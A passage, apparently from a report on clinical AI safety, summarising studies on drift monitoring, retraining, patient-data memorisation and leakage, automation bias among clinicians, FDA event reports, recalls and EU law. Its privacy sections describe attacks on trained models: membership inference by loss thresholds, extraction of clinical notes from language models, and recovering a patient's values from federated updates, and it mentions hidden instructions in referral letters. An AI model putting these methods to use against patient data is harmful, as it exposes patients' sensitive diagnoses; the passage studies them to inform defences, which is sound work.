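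A large health system can also monitor for drift more easily, because it has enough cases to plot AUROC week by week, which a small hospital can't do. Mass General Brigham, with about 240 sepsis cases a week, saw no drift in almost six months.

Because outcomes are slow and scarce, much recent work monitors the inputs or the model's outputs instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for doing this with formal hypothesis tests in place of manual checks. A typical test takes one sample of patients from the period when the model was known to work and one from recent weeks, and asks whether they could come from the same distribution. Subasri and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

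MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The measure is zero if the distributions match and grows as they become more different. The researchers applied it to the outputs of a trained model rather than to all 91 inputs, because comparing so many inputs at once takes far more data.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether changes in images and classifier outputs could reveal drift in 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The test detected a change during the first wave, with some delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly moved. When the team artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%,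 but the scores for individual diseases moved more.

The tests also need a lot of images. With samples of 500, the test never detected an increase in the proportion of men, however large the team made it, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the test, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%, a difference Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. A small provider might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the test would give it little early warning.

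An alarm also doesn't mean that anyone is at risk. Clalit Health Services in Israel monitors the inputs of a model that picks chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, the system detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, and staff traced it to a new test kit the laboratories had adopted in March (*A global log for medical AI* (2025)). The enzyme carried little weight in the model. In Toronto, by contrast, monitoring detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one.

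More fundamentally, tests on inputs cannot detect a change in P(y | x) if P(x) stays the same, because the patients look the same and the model gives the same scores. The COVID-19 model that overestimated deaths after vaccination could fail in this way. Only outcome data would reveal the failure, so a hospital that monitors inputs still has to collect some.

### When retraining helps and when it hurts

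Retraining a model can be an effective response to drift. Subasri and colleagues simulated the period from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day and compared several ways of updating their model. Updating it when the test detected a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings used the most recent 60 days of data, which left time for outcomes to become known.

They report that updating the model during the pandemic raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. An improvement is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. It would require the old model to have fallen to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, when in ordinary use it had scored at least 0.75 for every disease group they list. The team also tuned the window, threshold and sample size in the simulation, so the same settings may not be best at another hospital.

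The same study shows how retraining can fail. With longer training periods, the model learned chance patterns in the recent data (overfitting) and became less accurate for earlier kinds of patients (catastrophic forgetting). That loss would matter a great deal after a pandemic wave, when those patients return. Fine-tuning on more and more community hospital data steadily made the model worse at academic hospitals.

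Adding hospitals to the training data doesn't automatically help either. Training on all seven Toronto hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both kinds of site. But Zech and colleagues' model learned to recognise the source of its data, because their combined training set came from sources with very different disease rates. A developer who adds a hospital should at least check whether the model can now score well by identifying where a patient came from.

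A smaller repair is often safer. If only the prevalence has changed, adjusting the predicted odds or moving the threshold is enough. If a laboratory has switched to a new test kit, staff can convert its results to the old scale. Neither step changes what the model has learned, and a hospital can undo both quickly.

Frequent retraining can also leave too little time to test each version. In the Toronto simulation, the best interval between updates was 120 days. In that time, a hospital with 50 patients a day, 1% of whom have the condition, would see 60 confirmed cases. The hospital needs 70 to tell whether the last update made the model worse, so it would replace the model before it had enough cases.

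## Patient data leaked by models

Every time a hospital retrains a model on more patients' records, the model can later output some of that data. A large enough model can lower its loss on an unusual record by storing the record's details.

Memorisation means that a model retains details of one training record that it could not have worked out from other patients. In an example from *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), a model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record mentioned tuberculosis.

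### Clinical notes that a language model repeats

An attacker who can send text to a language model may get back passages from the patient notes it was trained on. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records and gave it the opening of each one. At least 30 consecutive tokens of the original appeared in 2.3% of the model's continuations when it was given the first 50 tokens, and in 28.2% when it was given the first 500. Without fine-tuning, the same model had a rate of 7.2% with 500 tokens, probably because much clinical wording is predictable.

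The outputs contained 3,192 pieces of legally protected information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The names include those of clinicians, so these figures don't show how many patients were identified. The attacker also needs the start of a record, which few outsiders have.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, simulated attackers who know less. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes with the names left in, then asked it to write a note about a patient. The table shows how well the generated notes distinguished patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without it, measured by AUROC.

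| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, clinician and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

An appointment reminder could contain all the details in the last row. To check whether the model was just guessing well, the team ran the same test on similar patients whose notes it had never seen. AUROC for those patients was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV.

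When the model indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but half of the test patients had had one. Among all patients in the training data, about 8% had. With that proportion and the same error rates, the model would be right about 80% of the time when it indicated an abortion, and an abusive partner might well act on a prediction that accurate.

The amount of copied text is a poorer guide to harm. Of the notes generated with the appointment details, 95.9% contained text from the patient's own record, but 36% of the copied tokens were template wording, such as lists of normal findings.

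Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model before the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training could make such leaks rarer or easier to trigger. Removing names from the notes would also take away the attacker's most useful prompt, but the software for this is imperfect. In 200 outputs, Li and colleagues found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, although 23 were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive details that the standard definition does not cover, such as family relationships.

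Rare sequences are especially easy to extract, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. Repetition adds to the risk, and clinicians often copy old notes into new ones. Deleting exact duplicates is not enough, because Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

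### Models of coded health records

Some foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) learn from sequences of diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes instead of free text. These models have leaked much less patient data so far.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the electronic health records (EHRs) of 228,508 patients, with a random letter, A or B, added to the end of each record. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the letter, so a model can recover it only by memorising it. The AUROC for predicting the letter was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, the level of chance, for others. A control model that the team deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

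They also gave the model just enough of each history to make it unique. For patients with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the model's continuations if the patient was in the training data and in 16.8% if not.

Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise found that age alone revealed almost nothing. Giving their model the first 50 codes of a record raised its AUROC for mental health diagnoses from 0.60 to 0.72, but some of this gain came from sound inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of CD8 immune cells. The researchers recommend extra checks for patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, mainly because they are easier to identify.

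Size relative to training data may partly explain the gap between the two kinds of model. Ronaghi's model had about nine parameters for every token of training notes, while Stibbe's had about one for every six tokens. The coded records also contained no names for an attacker to use.

### Synthetic scans that copy real ones

Hospitals sometimes hope to share synthetic scans in place of real ones. But the synthetic scans may be copies of patients' scans, so a recipient could obtain patient data without attacking the model. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on four data sets. They produced as many synthetic images as there were training images. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images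 were copies. The table gives the results for one family of models. Augmentation means randomly flipping and rotating the images during training.

| Data set | Training images | Memorised | Synthetic images that were copies | Memorised with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
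| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

Dar and colleagues used software to detect copies. When they ran it on X-rays that the model had not been trained on, it wrongly flagged 5.9% of them as memorised. False alarms could therefore account for most of the 5.6% that remained after augmentation, but not for most of the 32.6%.

As the X-ray training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 images, with the same number of passes through the data, the share of images memorised fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number memorised rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

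### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. The attacker usually has all or much of the record already and can query the model.

The simplest test uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the record before. The attacker takes records that the model never saw, calculates the loss on each, and picks a threshold τ that only 5% of them fall below. The rule for a new record x with label y is then:

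guess "member" if L(f(x), y) < τ

If 40% of the training records have a loss below τ, the test correctly identifies that 40% and wrongly flags 5% of other records. If only 5% of the training records do, the test is useless because it flags both groups at the same rate. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) also tries the test with paraphrased text, since a real attacker rarely has the exact wording.

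The weakness of the simple test is that easy records have a low loss whether or not the model saw them. A stronger test compares models that trained on the record with models that did not. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 chest X-ray classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. For each image they calculated

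θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the models' scores for that image, with and without the patient in training, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This θ is an AUROC for a single image. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, θ is Φ(1), or 0.84.

Two classifier designs built on the same image model diagnosed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.772 for a linear classifier and 0.766 for a small neural network. The membership test scored 0.694 on the linear classifier and 0.907 on the network. A developer who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have little reason to choose the linear classifier, the safer of the two.

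Averages also hide the patients at greatest risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect attack success for some patients even where the overall result was close to guessing. For example, if the test scores 0.99 for 50 patients and 0.50 for the other 9,950, the average is 0.502. The audit covered seven clinical data sets, including images, electrocardiograms and health records, according to Nature Asia. Larger models left more patients highly exposed. Under-represented groups were disproportionately exposed, whether the researchers grouped patients by disease, race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol.

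Askari and Golnari found that removing demographic information from the model did not change leakage. Leakage depended more on how unusual a patient's images were, the size of the classifier, and the length of training. Eniolade notes that small hospital data sets are also risky because models tend to overfit them.

### Reconstruction from weights and shared updates

Reconstruction recovers the record itself. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) warns that logistic regression, a simple and widely used method, is particularly exposed when the attacker has its weights. At the end of an ordinary logistic regression, the pushes from all the patients cancel out:

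Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 0 and Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

An attacker who has the weights and every training record except one can recover the missing patient's exact data, x. The known records give all the other terms, so the attacker can find the missing patient's (y − p)x and (y − p) by subtraction, then divide the first by the second to get x. Few real attackers have all the other records, so this is a worst case.

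The same division needs much less in federated learning, where the attacker is whoever runs the central server and sees each hospital's update. If a hospital takes one training step on one patient, the weights change by η(y − p)x and the model's constant term changes by η(y − p). If the constant changes by 0.008, the weight on age by 0.568 and the weight on lactate by 0.0336, dividing each weight's change by the constant's change gives the patient's age as 71 and lactate as 4.2.

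With 50 patients in the step, the division returns only a weighted mixture of their data. For image networks, the attacker can start from a random picture, calculate the update it would cause, and adjust the picture until that update matches the hospital's. This gets harder as the hospital includes more patients and takes more steps before sending an update. Hospitals can also encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the sum, but this also hides a malicious participant's update.

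Membership inference also works in this setting. Chang and colleagues cite a demonstration on models that estimate brain age from MRI scans, with both centralised and federated training. Keeping records inside the hospital, as federated training does, is therefore not enough to keep them private.

### When a leak identifies someone

A leak harms a patient when the attacker can identify the patient and learns something new about them. Ronaghi's attack with appointment details can reveal such information. A copied scan may show a new finding but has no name attached, so the attacker needs another way to link it to a person, such as an earlier scan of the same patient.

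How much an attacker learns by finding a known person in a model's training data depends on the data set. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes a hospital that trains a readmission model only on people with diabetes. Anyone who learns that Alice is in the training data learns that she probably has diabetes. If the hospital had trained the model on all its patients, the attacker would learn only that she had been treated there, which someone holding her hospital record would already know.

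*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attacker can infer a person's attributes with certainty only if the data set covers the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. But certainty is a high bar, since someone can lose a job over a probable diagnosis. At a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, Askari and Golnari's test found 12.4% of members for the neural network and 2.9% for the linear classifier. If 500 of a town's 10,000 residents were in the diabetes data, the test would flag 62 members and about 10 non-members with the neural network. About 87% of the people flagged would therefore be members, compared with about 60% with the linear classifier. To do this, the attacker would need every resident's X-rays.

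### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A membership test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can therefore find at most e^ε × 0.1% of members, plus δ. That limit is about 0.27% when ε = 1, far below the 12.4% above, but it exceeds 100% when ε = 8 and so guarantees no protection against this test.

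Differential privacy has to be defined per patient rather than per image. If the developer sets ε = 1 per image, a patient with ten images has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10.

During training, the developer usually caps the size of each patient's contribution to a step and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes what the model learns less precise, but it has less effect when each step averages over more patients. The cap most affects patients who differ from the rest. These patients are often the most exposed to membership inference, so the model may lose the most accuracy for the people who most need the protection.

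Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off between privacy and accuracy on medical images. Strict privacy budgets reduced accuracy, but very large ones barely reduced it and still stopped the reconstruction attacks they tried. This is plausible because rebuilding a scan takes thousands of pixel values, while membership, meaning whether a patient's data was used in training, is a single yes or no. A hospital worried about membership needs a stricter budget and has to accept a larger loss of accuracy. In a statement from the Technical University of Munich, TUM (2026), Georg Kaissis, who worked on both this study and the Nature audit by Knolle and colleagues, says that the changes "do not affect the model's calculations", which is too optimistic for strict budgets because they reduced accuracy.

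Simpler classifiers, shorter training and data augmentation can also reduce leakage, often with little loss of accuracy. But they don't guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Stealing the database instead

Researchers produced all the leaks above from models they had trained themselves. Criminals can more easily break into hospital systems through the old operating systems and image archives mentioned earlier or, as Chang and colleagues add, by using deceptive emails to install malicious software. They can then steal patient information or hold systems to ransom. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention a $20 million lawsuit against Stanford Hospital over leaked records, reported in 2011, long before hospitals had language models.

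Someone who steals a database gets complete records with names attached and does not have to guess which details are real. For most hospitals, patching old systems and restricting access to the archive probably protects more patients than differential privacy would.

When a hospital gives its model to others, they can test it for patient data as often as they like, and the hospital's access logs will not record those tests. The hospital also cannot recall the model file once others have downloaded it.

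## How failures come to light in use

A hospital that buys a clinical AI system rarely has the training data or weights, so it relies mainly on clinicians to notice wrong outputs. Other hospitals learn of these failures mainly through incident reports. Clinicians could also catch some attacks, such as adversarial changes to a scan, but only if they trust their own reading when it differs from the software's output.

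### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

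| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm, because a right suggestion presumably raises accuracy and the experiment had no unaided readings to compare with. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product.

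A study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested a commercial product and compared aided with unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. A manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch its software's misses should therefore plan for a sensitivity of about 39% on those cases. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases when readers used the tool (0.44 per second instead of 0.47), but this small difference hardly explains the drop in sensitivity.

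The readers were better at dismissing false alarms. On the 14 cancer-free cases the tool had marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The tool had also marked that mammogram, but with scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured them. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be in screening. Readers who rarely see a tool fail might trust it even more.

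### Physicians and language models

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the recommendations for the other three cases were equally useful to both groups, scores on the cases with planted errors fell by about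 28 points.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light adapts the earlier suggestion to run different models side by side. It may work less well outside the experiment, where models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In the trial, the researchers planted the errors in one model's answers.

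The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone, while the other groups saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with the model's mistakes left in.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model's (first) diagnosis | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Share of answers that matched a wrong (first) diagnosis |
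|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists therefore rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats, much better than the mammography results would suggest, though rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't mean finding the right one. The poor result for ranked lists is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. But the model's diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and some of those cases may have been harder.

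A doctor may give the same wrong answer as an AI model without having followed it, since a difficult case can mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in an adjusted 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. So roughly two-thirds of the matches with visible suggestions would have occurred anyway. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect.

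With the same assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker. The doctors couldn't look anything up with or without the assistant, which probably made it seem more useful than it would be in everyday practice.

### Errors in working clinics

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could send a patient's notes to GPT-4o for advice. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 115 (7.8%) it included a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug.

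Clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations. They appeared to adopt 42 in part and 25 in full, so 67 (58%) reached the final notes. By comparison, they changed their notes in response to the model in 38% of all consultations. Some of the 67 may be coincidences, where the clinician had already planned the same treatment. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients, and in 118 consultations the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes. Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as when the model expanded "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

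*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same clinics, with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It also judged the clinicians' responses unjustified in 716 of the cases, probably mostly because they hadn't fully followed sound advice. Oversight can therefore fail when clinicians don't follow sound advice as well as when they follow unsafe advice, and a hospital that teaches staff to distrust a tool may lose some of its benefit.

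Human review greatly reduces errors in draft notes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after a person checked the text. Omissions are harder to find than false statements because the reader has to remember what is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which may be too long for a busy clinic.

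The Kenyan trial found no safety problem, but it was too small to detect rare harms. Its researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Evidence about rare harms therefore has to come mostly from reports of individual events.

### What the FDA's event reports contain

The FDA collects reports of medical device problems in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also file reports, and clinicians and patients can do so voluntarily.

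In an early analysis, David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues examined 266 events involving AI devices, reported over six years. They found problems with data and algorithms, but problems in how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients, according to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Macquarie gives the example of people who had heart attacks while their consumer heart monitors displayed a normal rhythm, some of whom delayed seeking care. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and were not meant to, so the algorithm may have worked as designed.

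*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four largest product categories in its own breakdown account for only 82%. A large number of reports doesn't show that a product is unsafe, because the product may have many users or a manufacturer that reports problems conscientiously.

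Manufacturers and others classified 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report indicates that the device was responsible. In one injury report, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan revealed the mistake. The company investigated and blamed one of its analysts rather than the software.

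Many reports contain too little information to establish a cause. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports (25.2%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) had too little detail to tell.

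Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 events for 2015 to 2024. The most frequently reported problem was poor image quality (421 reports), while 103 reports concerned false negatives. A few reports describe what looks like a plain model error. In a 2024 report on an implanted heart monitor, for instance, the AI had classified an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as false. But most events involving AI devices are other kinds of problems, such as bad images, expired test strips and lost connections.

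### Recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer can recall a product by correcting it, for example with a software update, or by withdrawing it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. A quarter of the recalls came after about three years or more. The median probably understates the usual delay, because many of the devices were new and their faults may not have surfaced yet.

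A study in JAMA Health Forum, reported by MedTech Dive, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls occurred within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. Ren and colleagues counted the kinds of problem reported for 43 recalled devices. Twelve had problems of use, 11 had software problems, and 10 had wrong or unexpected output, with some devices in more than one group.

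Even when a product is recalled for wrong results, the cause may be an ordinary programming fault rather than the model. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of a glucose app, affecting 126,271 units, because the app could log the same reading twice, and a recall of CT scanner software that could label the orientation of images incorrectly. Either fault could lead to the wrong treatment. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware may cause many of the recalls, or faults in pure software may be harder to notice.

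Both studies connect recalls with weak clinical evidence. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Other differences between the devices explain part of this threefold gap. For devices with no information about a study, the recall rate was 1.39 times as high after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Requiring a study would still be sensible, since a study may find faults before they reach patients.

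In Ren's data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the safety notices that the researchers collected from 18 European countries. Manufacturers presumably learned of the problems with these 22 devices through their own tests or from customers. Only 52 of the 903 devices had any MAUDE report.

### Why model errors go unreported

Reporting systems developed around physical devices such as hip implants and stents, which can visibly break. A model's wrong prediction, however, may be part of normal operation. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, that error alone isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 have it. The model is clearly miscalibrated, but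 the problem is visible only when all 100 patients are considered together, and a MAUDE report describes one event. The form lists malfunction, injury and death as event types and has no category for lost calibration, distribution shift or poor results in one group of patients.

A decline in accuracy is also hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Suppose a manufacturer states that its tool detects 90% of cancers, which means it misses 10 in every 100. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses 20. A doctor who later discovers one of those 20 can't tell whether the tool would have caught it before the decline. The radiologist who signed the report missed the cancer too, so the hospital may record the case as human error, if it records it at all.

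Automation bias makes underreporting worse, because a clinician who accepts a wrong output usually doesn't know there is anything to report. When clinicians do notice a mistake, they correct it, and reporting it may seem pointless because no harm followed. Babic and colleagues note that a tool so poor that doctors ignore it is also unlikely to be reported.

Staff at the Kenyan clinics used the AI tool in 36,670 consultations over three months. If the rates in the reviewed sample applied to all of them, the tool made about 2,900 potentially harmful recommendations, including about 900 that raised major safety concerns. The second figure is close to the number of MAUDE reports that Babic and colleagues found for 823 devices over 14 years. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers assessed only one of the tool's four functions and a harmful recommendation is not a harmful event. But it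 suggests that reviewing a random sample of outputs finds far more model errors than waiting for reports.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. This would help with known changes, but manufacturers can't report a shift they haven't noticed. Detecting one requires comparing the device's predictions with outcomes or monitoring its inputs statistically.

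### Attacks on record

The attacks on clinical models described above were researchers' experiments, authorised tests or written scenarios. In November 2025, *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) reported that no large health-care data breach on the public record had come from an exploit specific to generative AI. Amanna and Shinde work for Google Cloud, and their paper promotes a security design for its services, so they had little reason to play down the threat. Their statement covers only large data breaches through generative AI and leaves open whether anyone has altered a scan, poisoned a training set or hidden an instruction in a referral letter.

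Ordinary cyberattacks on health care, which need no AI model, are common and well documented. In 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments. The portal reportedly had no second login check. Their ransomware disrupted billing and payments across the country for weeks. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and obtained an estimated 60 million records from hundreds of organisations, including health-care providers.

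The equipment used with clinical models has many known security weaknesses. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 count of 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products. Code to exploit 160 of these vulnerabilities was publicly available. They also list vulnerabilities in an image-archive server that could supply images to a breast-cancer detection tool, and in the Windows 7 computer sold with the camera for a tool that detects diabetic eye disease. A possible security flaw in an insulin pump's remote control led to a recall that affected more than 90,000 users. An attacker could use such flaws to alter the data a model receives.

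The lack of recorded attacks on clinical models is weak evidence that none have happened. A ransomware attacker locks the victim's computers and demands payment, so the victim always finds out, but an attacker who alters a model's output would usually want the change to go unnoticed. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose there had been 50 attacks on model outputs, each with a 1% chance that someone recognised it and made it public. The chance that none became public would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each ransomware attack had a 90% chance of becoming public, the chance that two attacks both stayed out of the public record would be only 1%.

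Attacks on models may also be rare, since stealing records or demanding a ransom probably pays better than changing a diagnosis. A large, crude attack that spoiled thousands of results would be hard to hide, so the lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against attacks of that kind than against the alteration of a single scan.

To confirm a small attack, an investigator would have to rule out the ordinary explanations for a wrong output. That requires the exact input the model received, the model version, and a record of who changed the patient's data. Amanna and Shinde consider it extremely difficult to prove from conventional logs that a document manipulated a language model. A hospital could therefore suspect an attack, investigate it properly, and still have to record it as an unexplained error.

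## Which clinical AI counts as high-risk in EU law

Hospitals rarely detect or report a model's errors, so much depends on what the manufacturer must show before sale. In the EU, software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or, for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties on matters such as training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

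The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Legislators have postponed them to 2027 and 2028, and are now negotiating whether they should ever apply directly to medical devices.

### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

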